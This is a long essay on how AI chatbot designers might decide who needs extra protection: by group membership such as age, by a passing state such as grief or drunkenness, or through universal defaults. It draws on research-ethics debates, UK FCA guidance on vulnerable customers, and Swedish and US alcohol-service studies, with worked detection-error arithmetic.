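# Vulnerability as a passing state or a user category in AI safety design

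## Two ways to decide who needs protection

In the design of AI products, a person is vulnerable when a product, decision or interaction is more likely than usual to harm them. Chatbot companies have to decide who gets extra protection, as hospitals, banks and shops had to before them. They can go by a group the person belongs to, most often people under 18, or by the person's condition at the time, such as grief, drunkenness, crisis or exhaustion. The two methods protect different people and fail in different ways.

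A hypothetical 41-year-old woman uses a chatbot in January to plan meals and check her spreadsheets. She sleeps well and sees her friends. In February her husband dies. By March she is sleeping three hours a night, drinking most evenings, and asking the same chatbot after midnight whether she should sell the house. Her date of birth and everything else on her account are unchanged, so a rule that depends only on whether she is an adult treats her the same in March as in January.

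Group-based protection applies to members of a listed group. For example, a shop refuses to sell cigarettes to anyone below the legal age. State-based protection responds to signs of a temporary condition and should end when the condition ends. For example, a team doctor takes off a player who looks dazed after a blow to the head and lets the player return once the symptoms have cleared. A universal default covers everyone in a setting, so nobody has to identify who needs protection. For example, the railing around a viewing platform protects all visitors, whether they are toddlers, drunk adults or sober adults.

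A safeguard's trigger is the fact or signal that switches it on. In the shop the trigger is a birth date, and on the pitch it is a dazed look. Category-based protection does nothing for the widow in March. State-based protection helps her if a person or some software notices the change, and a universal default gives her the same protection as everyone else.

### Lists and their critics

Much of the argument about triggers comes from research ethics, which sets rules for experiments on people. Its founding documents, the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, relied on informed consent to protect every participant. In 1979 the US commission that wrote the Belmont Report kept consent and added a list of groups that needed special attention, among them racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a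 concept of vulnerability*, trace a lasting confusion to that step. The commission held that research can harm anyone and that it can harm some people more than others, but it never worked out how the two claims fit together. It also listed people for at least three different reasons: they might be unable to consent, easy to pressure, or more likely to get hurt, so a prisoner and a patient with advanced cancer could be on the same list for reasons that have little in common.

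The lists of vulnerable groups grew over time. Iltis (2009), in *Vulnerability in Biomedical Research*, quotes an older version of the US federal rule that names children, prisoners, pregnant women, mentally disabled people and people with little money or education. International guidelines go further, and *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* gives a longer list of the conventional groups, including nursing-home residents, refugees and junior members of hierarchies. Few drafters explained what the groups share. *Vulnerability in research ethics*, a systematic review of the guidelines, found only ten documents that attempt to define vulnerability, and twenty that name vulnerable subjects without explaining why they were chosen.

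In 2004 Carol Levine, Ruth Faden, Christine Grady and colleagues argued that lists of this kind cover too many people and still miss others. Levine explained in an interview for *Group questions value of vulnerability designation* (2005) that almost everyone belongs to some vulnerable group at some point in life, and that two members of the same group may differ greatly in how well they can weigh a study's risks. A person with a rare genetic disease may be on no list, yet be easy to pressure into a trial of an experimental therapy. Lists also draw attention to whether participants can consent and away from whether the study is dangerous.

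Over-inclusion can harm the people it is meant to protect. Rogers and colleagues point out that ethics committees trying to protect children, pregnant women, the elderly and people with mental illness have often excluded them from research altogether. As a result, doctors know less about which treatments work for these patients.

Levine's group proposed looking harder at certain studies, whoever takes part in them. A study would get "special scrutiny" if it tried a novel or irreversible intervention on humans for the first time, carried a risk of serious harm with no medical benefit to offset it, or raised an ethical question on which there was no consensus. This is a universal default for a risky setting, because the extra care depends on the study and reaches every participant. Levine still wanted special protection for children and clearer rules for research on people with mental illness,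 and complained in the interview that some readers had misread the argument as a call to abolish groups.

In a 2009 article, the bioethicist Florencia Luna objected to fixed labels that mark whole subpopulations as vulnerable, and proposed thinking of vulnerability in layers instead. Each layer is an exposure to something specific under specific conditions. A person can acquire layers and lose them again "one by one", a phrase of Luna's quoted in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a case study of psychiatric patients whom researchers leave out of genetic studies. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* repeats Luna's example that a woman is not vulnerable simply because she is a woman. She becomes vulnerable if she lives in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and cannot read.

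The widow in the example has at least three layers by March: bereavement, lack of sleep and alcohol. The layers need not end together, since she might stop drinking in April and grieve for two more years. Luna later added the idea of a cascade, where one layer sets off others, which seems a fair description of how drink affects sleep and lost sleep affects judgement. The scheme describes her far better than any list could, but it is hard to apply because somebody must find out which layers a person has this week. An ethics committee with a protocol and a month to think can attempt that, but it is much less clear that a chatbot can do so halfway through a conversation with a stranger.

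Consumer protection went through a similar argument. European consumer law identifies vulnerable consumers by traits such as age. In 2005, Stacey Baker, James Gentry and Terri Rittenburg argued against this approach and defined consumer vulnerability as "a state of powerlessness that arises from an imbalance in marketplace interactions". They held that it results from a combination of momentary states, lasting characteristics and outside conditions, and that it can be temporary. Hamilton, Dunnett and Piacentini adopt the same view in the *Introduction* to their work on consumer vulnerability, and list moments when people tend to feel it, such as losing a job, falling ill, becoming a parent and losing someone close. A widow choosing a coffin is vulnerable in this sense, but she may not be when she buys shares ten years later.

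Researchers adopted the definition more readily than the practice. Riedel, Messenger and colleagues (2022), in *Consumers experiencing vulnerability*, reviewed 310 studies from 2010 to 2019 and found that researchers had often sorted consumers by a single factor, most commonly money or age. Those who cited the 2005 definition frequently kept its opening clause about powerlessness and dropped the rest, which covers momentary states. Convenience is surely part of the reason. Researchers can ask for a birth year in one survey question, but finding people in the weeks after a bereavement takes luck or a lot of recruiting. Riedel and colleagues also record an older definition, by Suraj Commuri and Ahmet Ekici, that is still useful. It treats vulnerability as the sum of a component from a person's class or group and a component from a passing state.

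A further question is where vulnerability comes from. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013), in *Vulnerability*, distinguish three sources:

- Inherent vulnerability comes with having a body and needing other people. Hunger, illness and loneliness belong here.
- Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as a flood, a lost job or a hostile government.
- Pathogenic vulnerability arises when an abusive relationship, an unjust institution or a badly designed remedy makes people more exposed than they were.

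Inherent vulnerability can pass quickly, as hunger does after a meal, and situational vulnerability may be "short term, intermittent, or enduring", so the two terms don't separate lasting vulnerability from passing vulnerability. Mackenzie and colleagues show the range of situational vulnerability with a flood. An insured family in a rich country recovers from the loss of its home, while a family in a poor country with no state help may never recover. Their second distinction, between dispositional (potential) and occurrent (actual) vulnerability, is closer to the contrast between groups and states, because a group rule mostly acts on potential vulnerability while a state rule tries to act on actual vulnerability. For example, all fertile women of childbearing age could suffer life-threatening complications in childbirth, but whether a particular pregnant woman is in danger now depends on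 factors such as her health, her income and her access to medical care.

The pathogenic category matters most for anyone designing safeguards, because it covers protection that backfires. Rogers and colleagues give the example of the Northern Territory Emergency Response, which Australia's federal government began in 2007 after an inquiry into the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children. They argue that the programme treated whole communities as incompetent and created new vulnerabilities among the people it was supposed to help. The same could happen to the widow on a smaller scale. If the chatbot detects distress at one in the morning and ends the conversation, she is still awake and still drinking, with nobody to talk to.

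### What group rules get right

The critics seem to have the stronger case so far, but some of them also make a good argument for groups. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) builds on Luna and on Mackenzie and colleagues to propose governing situations instead of groups. Yet it concedes that the most important risk to minors may never show up in what they type. It warns that thousands of ordinary, pleasant conversations with a machine could teach a child what to expect from a relationship before the child is able to question the lesson. Because no single exchange looks wrong, a detector that watches for signs of trouble would miss the risk, and the child's age is the only warning available.

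This argument covers any risk that is lasting, predictable from group membership and invisible in a given conversation. Childhood fits that description well, but old age fits it much less well because people age so differently. Although the risk of illness rises with age on average, *Vulnerability, ageism, and health* warns that a statistical correlation does not justify a conclusion about a particular older person. Giving every user over 75 a simplified and more cautious chatbot would insult many people to reach the minority who need it.

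Childhood is also unusually convenient for rule-makers because it is a temporary condition whose legal end, unlike the end of grief, can be dated years ahead.

Many conditions fall between fixed and brief. Diabetes does not go away, but the danger it poses rises and falls. Depression can lift and come back. Poverty may last for decades and still be much worse in the last week of the month. In marketing research, *Consumer vulnerability dynamics and marketing* describes vulnerability as having a breadth and a depth that both vary over time, and traces the paths consumers take from one state to another. On this view, a group and a state differ in degree, according to how long the trigger stays informative about a person's vulnerability.

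A designer therefore has to decide when a safeguard should lapse. Suppose a product adds safeguards when a user with recurring depression has a bad fortnight. Removing them on the first cheerful day would discard evidence about the chance of another episode, but never removing them would mean treating someone who is well for most of the year as a patient for all of it. Some period in between must be better than either, but it will differ between conditions, and the philosophical literature contains no method for choosing it.

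### Counting the mistakes

Any trigger will sometimes be wrong. A false positive flags someone who does not need the safeguard, and a false negative misses someone who does. Statisticians measure these errors with sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the trigger flags, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag.

The chance that a particular flag is correct is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are in the condition. Sensitivity and specificity don't determine it on their own, because it also depends on prevalence, the share of all users who are in the condition.

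PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line counts the people whom the trigger flags correctly. The bottom line counts everyone it flags, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a detector of acute crisis has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1% of users are in crisis. Out of 10,000 users, 100 are in crisis, and the detector correctly flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Only 90 of the 585 flagged users are in crisis, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 15%. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate among the many people who don't have it can produce far more false flags than correct ones.

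Even if the detector caught every real case (100% sensitivity), the PPV would rise only to 17%. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would bring it to 48%. Prevalence matters even more in this example. If the company ran the original detector only on a service where 20% of users were in crisis, such as a helpline, the PPV would be 82%. An accuracy figure from a clinic or a helpline is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms the same detector would raise among the general public.

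Group rules can look better on these measures than they are, because an identity check can establish almost perfectly whether a person belongs to a group but can't show whether belonging to it means being in danger. Levine objected to errors about whether membership means danger. A rule that protects only under-18s has a sensitivity of zero for adults in crisis, however well the company checks ages.

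A universal default is an extreme case of the same formula. It covers everybody, so its sensitivity is 100%, its specificity is zero, and its PPV equals the prevalence. If 1% of the people on a viewing platform would fall without a railing, the other 99% don't need it. People accept this because a railing barely inconveniences steady visitors, but they would object strongly if the safeguard were a locked account or a call to the police.

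## British financial rules that treat vulnerability as a changing risk

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, lenders, insurers and investment firms, has advised firms on how to treat customers such as the widow who asks a chatbot whether to sell her house. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), usually known as FG21/1, defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care.

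Under the FCA's wording about care, a firm can be a cause of the problem. In one FCA example, a borrower falls ill and can't keep up with mortgage payments. If the lender refuses to ease the payments, the borrower may turn to a more expensive lender and end up deeper in debt. Mackenzie and colleagues would call this pathogenic vulnerability, because the original lender made the borrower more exposed to harm.

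The FCA asks firms to think of vulnerability as "a spectrum of risk". Every customer is somewhere on it and moves along it over a lifetime, sometimes briefly, as during a hospital stay, and sometimes for years, as in long-term unemployment. Four "drivers" push people towards the riskier end:

- Health covers illnesses and conditions that affect everyday tasks.
- Life events include bereavement, job loss and the end of a relationship.
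- Resilience means the ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock.
- Capability covers knowledge of money and confidence in handling it, as well as literacy and digital skills.

The table of drivers includes both lasting traits, such as learning difficulties, and passing states, such as divorce. So far the scheme resembles the lists in research ethics, but the FCA treats a characteristic as a reason to look for a need and accepts that some people with it will not be vulnerable.

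The FCA also suggests that firms avoid the word "vulnerable" when they talk to customers, who may not want the label, and focus on what could harm the person and what would help. This focus is also practical, because the next call handler can act on a note that reads "send letters in large print" but not on one that reads only "vulnerable".

### A category that covers half the country

The FCA counts people with these characteristics in its large Financial Lives survey. In February 2020, 46% of UK adults (24.1 million people) had at least one. In a separate survey in October 2020, during the pandemic, the figure was 53%, which the FCA described as an increase of more than 3 million people in eight months.

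The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) found that 49% of UK adults, or 26.4 million people, had characteristics of vulnerability in May 2024, down from 52% in 2022. The 2024 figure is higher than the one for February 2020, but the two aren't directly comparable because the FCA added questions in 2022 on matters such as emotional resilience, learning difficulties and financial abuse. On the original questions, the share fell from 51% in 2017 to 44% in 2024, so the added questions account for five points of the latest figure.

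A category this large can't work as a test for who gets special treatment. Suppose that 2% of a bank's customers are about to make a serious financial mistake because of their circumstances, and that all of them belong to the 49%. If the bank flagged everyone in the category, about 4% of its flags would be correct, compared with 2% if it flagged every customer. The bank would have sorted all its customers for a small improvement, and any burdensome safeguard, such as a delay on large payments, would still fall on about half of them.

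Old age is a poor stand-in for vulnerability as the FCA defines it. In 2024, 53% of people aged 18 to 24 had a characteristic of vulnerability, compared with 41% of those aged 65 to 74 and 44% of those aged 75 and over. The figure for the oldest group is probably somewhat low, because people who don't use the internet rarely answer the survey and the FCA could no longer correct for this in 2024. Unemployment and low income are far better predictors. Among unemployed people, 76% had a characteristic of vulnerability, as did 73% of people with a household income below £15,000. This is partly circular, because low financial resilience is itself one of the characteristics.

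Combinations of characteristics are a better guide to which customers have trouble than the broad category of vulnerability. In consumer research the FCA commissioned in 2024, 15% of people in vulnerable circumstances had failed to get information they needed from a financial firm, compared with 13% of everyone else. Among people who had poor health, a recent negative life event and low resilience, the figure was 32%.

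### What firms have to do

Under FG21/1, staff should respond when a customer has told the firm about a need, when there are clear signs of one, or when a colleague has left a relevant note on the file. The signs include payments that stop suddenly, repeated unarranged overdrafts, mention of medication, shortness of breath, and remarks such as "I can't hold on all day" or "I hate these press buttons".

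Hating phone menus is a very weak sign of poor health, since many healthy people hate them too. The FCA can tolerate such false positives because it wants only a mild response. A member of staff who notices a sign should gently ask whether it affects what the customer needs, or offer a service that might help. If the customer clearly doesn't want to say more, it may be reasonable to stop asking. Staff should encourage customers to disclose vulnerability, but the FCA does not expect them to seek it out.

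Once a firm knows about a customer's need, it should adapt to it and record it so that the customer doesn't have to explain again. A lender might reduce payments for a fixed period after an illness without changing the contract. For customers who deal with the firm only online, the FCA suggests text boxes where they can describe their needs, and tools that offer help when somebody hovers over a page for a long time.

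Some of the recommended measures don't require firms to detect vulnerability. Several banks let any customer block payments to gambling companies. One firm that serves older people invites every new customer to name a second contact, such as a relative, who can step in if the customer later goes into hospital or loses the capacity to manage money. Customers can choose both measures before trouble starts, when they are in a better position to decide.

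The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that took effect in July 2023, raised the standard by requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for all retail customers. Firms must monitor their customers' outcomes and find out why any group does worse. They must also include "appropriate friction" in their processes, which means steps that slow customers down enough to understand and weigh their options. An app might show a second screen before a large transfer, and a cooling-off period is a stronger version. Friction applies even to customers who have told the bank nothing about their circumstances, so it is closer to a universal default than to state-based protection.

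### A widow at the bank

Suppose the widow goes into her branch in early March and says that her husband has died. One of the FCA's case studies describes a bank that handled this situation well. Staff offered a newly bereaved customer a separate room and a specialist adviser, who explained the process and cancelled her partner's direct debits. They were acting on what the customer herself had told them, which is probably one of the most reliable signs that a customer needs help.

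Next the adviser should write down what the customer needs. The FCA recommends the TEXAS method, which grew out of research on mental health and debt collection. The adviser thanks the customer for the information, explains how the bank will use it, and either gets her explicit consent or checks that she doesn't object. The adviser then asks a few questions about her situation and points her to further help inside or outside the bank.

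In April her husband's life insurance pays out. FG21/1 specifically mentions people with a life-insurance payout to invest as an example of temporarily vulnerable customers who may need extra time to decide, which a firm may choose to give them. The bank could leave the money in a savings account and arrange to talk about investments in the summer. She would lose a few months of possible returns, but nobody would have told her she is unfit to manage her money.

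At some point the widow should go back to being an ordinary customer. The FCA gives the example of an energy company. When its staff expect a vulnerability to be short-lived, they agree a review date with the customer and put a reminder flag on the account. A bank could likewise agree to call the widow in September and ask whether she still wants the extra help. This is a modest but sensible way to decide when a safeguard should lapse, because the bank doesn't have to guess how long her grief will last.

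Banks have a mixed record in practice. For a review published in March 2025, the FCA asked seven banks and building societies how they handled bereavement and power of attorney, the legal arrangement that lets one person manage another's affairs. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) describes some good practice. Some firms had a specialist team for all bereavement cases, and some kept central records that staff across most of the retail business could see. Some had dropped or relaxed call-time targets for staff who deal with vulnerable customers, so that they had no reason to hurry a distressed caller.

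Staff followed a fixed procedure with other customers. In power-of-attorney cases, some staff made no adjustment for representatives who were acutely distressed, and one customer was required to prove their identity at a branch when visiting was not feasible. Call handlers at some firms did not look at their colleagues' notes. The FCA reported that some individuals and their representatives could not get money to pay essential bills, and that others struggled to get help in an emergency such as a mental health crisis. For our widow, having her account frozen in the week of the funeral would be worse than the firm having no bereavement policy.

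### What the 2025 review measured

The bereavement work was part of a larger exercise described in the FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*. The FCA analysed a voluntary multiple-choice survey of 725 firms and asked 29 firms in 12 markets more detailed questions about their customers' outcomes. It also commissioned the research with 1,500 consumers, interviewed experts and reanalysed several years of Financial Lives data.

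In the survey, 88% of firms reported full or strong action to train frontline staff and make sure that employees understood their role. More than 85% of those in retail markets reported significant action to consider vulnerable customers when designing products. But only 29% said they tested how a product affected such customers and whether it met their needs. Firms rated themselves, and since the survey was voluntary, those with little to report may have been less likely to answer it.

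Most of the 29 firms examined more closely could not show that they effectively monitored outcomes for vulnerable customers and acted on what they found. Often they had not worked out what a good outcome would be, or they measured what was easy to measure, such as whether staff followed the call procedure or how long it took to transfer a dead customer's funds. A bank with that kind of data could know that it transferred a dead man's savings in nine days, but not whether his widow could pay for heating in the meantime. Most of the firms therefore could not tell whether the protections had failed, and these findings do not prove that they had.

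An earlier FCA survey of wealth managers found that 24% of portfolio managers with retail clients, and 49% of stockbroking firms with retail clients, had not identified any vulnerable customers. Wealthy people are less likely to have the listed characteristics, but the difference is too small to explain this. In 2024, 37% of adults in households with incomes of £50,000 or more had at least one, so a firm with a few dozen clients that has identified none as vulnerable has almost certainly not looked for them.

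### Who tells the bank

The system relies heavily on customers telling firms about their circumstances, so it matters how many do. Critical Research's *Vulnerability review* (2024), the consumer study behind the FCA's findings, surveyed 1,500 people in March and April 2024, including 1,000 in vulnerable circumstances, and interviewed 20 people at length. About 4 in 10 of those in vulnerable circumstances had ever told any financial firm about their situation. Only 19% felt that a provider had encouraged them to.

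People had different reasons for not telling their financial providers about their circumstances. A woman with a heart condition thought it had "nothing to do with" them, and she may well have been right. A man with a gambling addiction expected the bank to stop him gambling, and he didn't want to deal with it that way. Others felt ashamed or feared a worse deal. People with mental health conditions or anxiety were among the least likely to say anything, so a trigger that depends on disclosure tends to miss the people who find it hardest to call the bank.

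Those who did disclose mostly had a decent experience. Of them, 74% agreed that the provider asked the right questions, 57% felt that it cared and 58% said it made changes. A man with anxiety told his bank that he was panicking about a rent increase, and the employee he spoke to then phoned him every three weeks to check on him. A blind woman's providers, by contrast, kept asking her to read out reference numbers. They always made adjustments in the end, but she had to explain herself again each time.

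A separate survey of 2,000 people for Smart Money People, a financial review site, had similar results. According to The Independent, 52% of the vulnerable people who had told a provider about their situation said the provider treated them better afterwards.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that disclosure would help everyone equally. Interviews by Critical Research suggest that people are more likely to disclose when they can see what the firm could do for them, so those who disclosed were probably easier to help than those who didn't. If 4 in 10 disclose and 58% of those get some change, only about a quarter of people in vulnerable circumstances have received an adjustment after disclosing. Some of the rest never needed one. But the 4 in 10 includes anyone who has ever disclosed anything to any provider, so the share who have told their current bank about their current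 difficulties must be smaller.

### Old notes and vague duties

Recording a need spares people from repeating themselves, but the record can easily outlast the need. A note saying "recently bereaved, allow extra time" is useful at first but slightly insulting three years later, when the widow wants to buy shares. FG21/1 praises a wealth manager that periodically reviews its clients' circumstances, as well as the energy company that sets review dates. The 2025 findings on notes concern the opposite failure, in which staff ignored current information, so it is hard to say how often banks act on outdated information. Chatbots that store notes about a user's distress face the same problem, and they have no branch manager who might remember that the user has recovered.

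The other weakness is that the duties are vague. The FCA states that FG21/1 is not a checklist and that firms need not adopt any specific action in it. They must still meet the general principles behind it, above all the duty to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. The duties are general with good reason, since an insurer and a payday lender need different procedures and no drafter could list every circumstance that makes a customer vulnerable. But this makes a breach harder to prove than, for example, the sale of cigarettes to a 15-year-old. To show that a bank gave a grieving customer too little flexibility, the FCA has to reconstruct the conversation and argue about what a reasonable bank would have done.

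So far the FCA has relied mainly on persuasion. After the bereavement review, it wrote to the firms that "no firm can afford to be complacent", sent each one individual feedback and promised to follow up, according to LBC's *Some banks ‘adding to stress’ of bereaved, warns regulator*. The FCA also investigates firms, and in July 2026 it had 11 open investigations that touched on the Consumer Duty, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View+* (2026). That is not many for a duty that covers the whole of retail finance.

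Progress has been slow. In July 2026 the FCA published another review, based on a qualitative survey of 38 firms (CMS, *FCA Review*, 2026). Many firms, when asked how they adapted products for vulnerable customers, instead described how they identified them (Tuahene, *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*, 2026). Later that month the FCA found that some firms' monitoring frameworks still did not clearly define good and poor outcomes (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring*, 2026), much the same complaint it had made 16 months earlier.

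The FCA has nevertheless kept FG21/1 in force and decided in 2025 against new requirements. Its main reason was that the firms, trade associations, consumer organisations and academics it consulted found the guidance useful alongside the Consumer Duty. They asked for more case studies, which the FCA published. The FCA also cited the complexity and changing nature of vulnerability, and said it would rather keep working with firms to improve their practice. In July 2026 it added a note to the guidance directing firms to its newer Consumer Duty pages on monitoring data.

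The agreement of consumer groups carries some weight because they have no interest in light rules. But the FCA mostly gathered opinions about whether the document helps firms, and the evidence on customers is weaker. Wiles notes in *FCA publishes review of firms’ treatment of vulnerable customers* that improvements the FCA saw at individual firms had not yet appeared in the national survey data. The experts also asked for more guidance on customers who never disclose their circumstances, including those a firm cannot observe directly. About 6 in 10 people in vulnerable circumstances have never told a financial firm about them.

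## Alcohol sales: the age limit and the ban on serving drunk customers

Bartenders can often see that customers are drunk without being told. They must also enforce an age limit, so they apply one rule based on group membership and another based on a passing state. Swedish bars may not serve anyone who is under 18 or obviously drunk. In the United States the age limit is 21, and every state except Florida and Nevada bans sales to obviously drunk customers, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

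Sellers can easily check a customer's age by asking for an identity document and comparing the birth date with today's date. *Project ARM* (Toomey, Wagenaar and colleagues, 2001) describes a US training scheme that made this even simpler by giving bar managers a calendar with the cut-off birth date for a legal sale.

No document shows whether a customer is drunk, so servers learn to look for fumbling with keys or cash, swaying, slurred speech and stumbling (*Professional Development to Improve Responsible Beverage Service Training*). British staff also judge by eye rather than with a breath test, according to *An exploratory randomised controlled trial of a premises-level intervention*. Two honest bartenders can disagree about whether a man is drunk, exhausted or recovering from a stroke. *Reducing intoxication among bar patrons* names the lack of a standard, validated measure of intoxication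 as one reason the authorities struggle to enforce the ban.

### Actors at the bar

Researchers use actors to test the ban on serving drunk customers. In Stockholm, an actor staggers up to the bar, slurs his order, has trouble focusing his eyes and fumbles with the payment, while an observer sits nearby. In the United States, researchers test the age limit by sending in buyers who look underage and show no identification. The share of visits that end in a refusal measures the trigger's sensitivity, at least for customers this conspicuous.

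Toomey, Mark and colleagues (2024), in *Does a place of last drink initiative affect the likelihood of alcohol*, sent actors pretending to be drunk into 396 bars and restaurants in Minnesota. Staff served them in 98% of the visits.

The pandemic may have made this result worse than usual. Newswise's *Restaurants and bars overserve alcohol despite policy designed to deter them* notes that bars were short of staff when the study took place. But other American results are also poor. Toomey's group had earlier tested 223 bars and restaurants and 132 shops, and nearly eight in ten sold alcohol to the actors, according to a summary by the ATTC Network. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 21% of 300 bars and restaurants refused, according to Medical Xpress.

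Minnesota's sellers did much better at enforcing the age limit. *Likelihood of Illegal Cannabis Sales to Underage Buyers in Minnesota* (Delehanty and Toomey, 2025) reports a small 2022 study in which 17 of 57 businesses (30%) sold alcohol to a buyer who looked underage. *Long-term effects of an alcohol prevention program at licensed premises* (Elgán, Andréasson and Gripenberg, 2024) allows a closer comparison, because it reports tests of both rules in Stockholm over the same five years.

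| Place and year | Refused an actor playing drunk | Refused a buyer who looked underage |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 1996 | 5% | 55% |
| Stockholm, 2001 | 70% | 68% |
| Minnesota, about 2022 | 2% | 70% |

In 1996 Stockholm's bars were eleven times as likely to refuse a young-looking customer as a drunk one. By 2001 the difference had disappeared, although bartenders had no better instrument for measuring drunkenness. So the lack of a document that proves drunkenness, as an ID proves age, can't be the whole reason sellers ignore it.

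The comparison has limits. Delehanty and Toomey do not say how many of the 57 businesses were bars, although a sample of that size is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a gap between 2% and 70%. *Can I have a beer, please?* (2004) explains that the young-looking buyers in Stockholm were 18, the legal age in bars there, so a bartender who served one of them may have guessed the age correctly. The drunk actors showed obvious signs, and real customers with subtler ones would probably be served more often.

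The tests with actors playing drunk also don't measure specificity, because they don't count how often staff refuse real customers who seem drunk but are sober. Staff could repeatedly refuse a man whose speech is slurred after a stroke, and none of these figures would show it.

### How Stockholm raised its refusal rate

The improvement followed a programme called STAD, a Swedish abbreviation for "Stockholm prevents alcohol and drug problems". Its organisers used the embarrassing 5% figure to bring the licensing board, the police, restaurant owners, nightclub owners and the staff union into one steering group, which met six times a year. In 2001 the members signed an agreement setting out what each had to do.

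Bar staff took a two-day course on alcohol law, age checks and the stages of intoxication, with a three-hour session on handling conflict. More than 9,000 had taken it by 2016, and the licensing board required it for venues open until 1 a.m. or later. The board also raised its yearly inspections from about 1,600 in 1997 to more than 4,000 in 2016. Inspectors and police coached staff as well as checking on them, but the board also revoked an average of 26 licences a year.

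Bars refused to serve actors playing drunk customers in 5% of 92 visits in 1996, 47% of 103 visits in 1999 and 70% of 100 visits in 2001. The 2016 rate, 77% of 146 visits, was not clearly different from the 2001 rate. An early evaluation linked the programme to a 29% fall in police-reported violence.

It is harder to say how much of this the programme caused. At first the organisers trained staff only in the northern part of central Stockholm and kept the southern part as a control area, but by 1999 refusals had risen equally in both. Elgán and colleagues attribute this to bar staff who changed jobs and took their training with them. That is plausible, but press coverage of the first test could have had the same effect.

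Two sports arenas provide somewhat better evidence. Before the programme started inside the arenas, bars there had untrained staff and refused to serve actors pretending to be drunk 32% of the time, while nearby bars with trained staff refused 68% of the time. Two years after it started, the arena bars refused 57% of the time and the nearby bars 73%.

None of these results isolates the effect of training from that of inspections or cooperation. Earlier research had found that training has little effect by itself, which is why STAD combined the three. Attempts to copy the programme have had mixed results. One in Oslo did not reduce violence, and apparently did not reduce sales to drunk customers either. In a submission to the Swedish government, STAD (2026) wrote that nearly 200 Swedish municipalities use the method to some extent, but that studies outside Stockholm have not found results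 as good.

Minnesota had tried a much weaker approach. In about half of the places Toomey and colleagues visited, the police had a scheme for asking people involved in crashes and other alcohol-related incidents where they had their last drink, so that bars named repeatedly could be warned or penalised. Bars in those areas served the actors in 99% of visits, compared with 97% elsewhere. According to Newswise, most of the agencies responsible did not regularly contact the bars, and most of those that did follow up imposed no penalties.

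Few American bars have much reason to worry about the ban on serving drunk customers. The University of Minnesota's *Study of alcohol overservice finds a lack of enforcement* reports that fewer than one in four of the 1,024 local police agencies surveyed said they enforced it. A bartender who refuses a drunk customer loses a sale and may get an argument, but probably won't be penalized for pouring the drink. In interviews about Australian music venues, *Exploring the role of commercial actors and structures* found a suspicion that alcohol revenue outweighs the cost of possible penalties.

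Stricter enforcement seems to reduce heavy drinking in bars and other licensed places. *Enhanced Enforcement of Laws to Reduce Alcohol Overservice Among Licensed Establishments* (Tomedi, Roeber and colleagues, 2018) used health surveys to study a campaign in New Mexico. Among people who binged in licensed places, the share who had eight or more drinks on one occasion fell from 42.1% in 2004–2005 to 22.6% in 2007–2008. The share hardly changed among those who binged at home or in other unlicensed places, so a general decline in drinking is an unlikely explanation.

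Refusal also places a fairly small burden on customers. Feltmann, Gripenberg and Elgán, in *Compliance to the Alcohol Law*, tested 12 bars at a Swedish music festival and found that staff refused 38 of 52 orders from actors playing drunk. In 28 of those cases the server suggested a non-alcoholic drink. A sober customer refused by mistake would be annoyed, but could usually show that the server was wrong or go to another bar.

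Even in Stockholm, refusals depended on more than how drunk the customer seemed. In 2016, eight actors played the same drunk scene, but bars refused one of them in 48% of visits and another in 96%. Elgán and colleagues suspect that physical appearance played a part. All the actors were men, so the study can't show whether bartenders treat drunk women differently.

### What age limits achieve

An age limit needs enforcement too. In the early 1990s about half of Minnesota's alcohol sellers sold to young-looking buyers. By 1998, after communities had trained retailers and set up monitoring programmes, 26% did. In 2023 Delehanty and Toomey tested 125 shops in one Minnesota city, all selling products with THC, the intoxicating compound in cannabis. The state had set a minimum age of 21 but did not yet register or monitor the shops, and 56% of them sold to young-looking buyers who showed no identification.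 In California, where licensed cannabis shops must have security staff check identification at the entrance, all 50 shops in a 2020 study refused entry to such buyers.

An age limit can reduce harm even if many sellers ignore it. American states raised their drinking ages to 21 in the 1970s and 1980s, and fatal crashes among young drivers generally fell, though economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused. In 2009 the economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin compared Americans just below and just above 21. They found that people drink on about a fifth more days once they turn 21, and that their death rate jumps by about 9%, mainly because of road accidents, alcohol-related deaths and suicides. Since people hardly change in other ways on their 21st birthday, this is good evidence that the limit had been reducing both drinking and deaths.

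Like any age rule, though, the limit does nothing for a 45-year-old who has already had nine beers.

### What a chatbot can tell about drinking

A text-only chatbot has fewer signs of drunkenness to judge by than a bartender does. It can't see swaying or hear slurred speech, and the user's phone may correct misspellings before the message arrives. Age is easier to check than drunkenness in a bar, but online services often have to guess it, and they make mistakes.

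In a 2011 research competition, teams built software to tell drunk speakers from sober ones by a single utterance, and the winner scored 73%, according to *Survey on biomarkers in human vocalizations* (2024). Suppose this means that the software classified 73% of the drunk speakers and 73% of the sober ones correctly, and that 5% of the people using a voice assistant one evening are drunk. Of 10,000 users, it would correctly flag 365 as drunk and wrongly flag 2,565, so only about one flag in eight would be right. Newer software may well do better, but it would have to wrongly flag far fewer sober users before a company could safely restrict anyone because of a flag.

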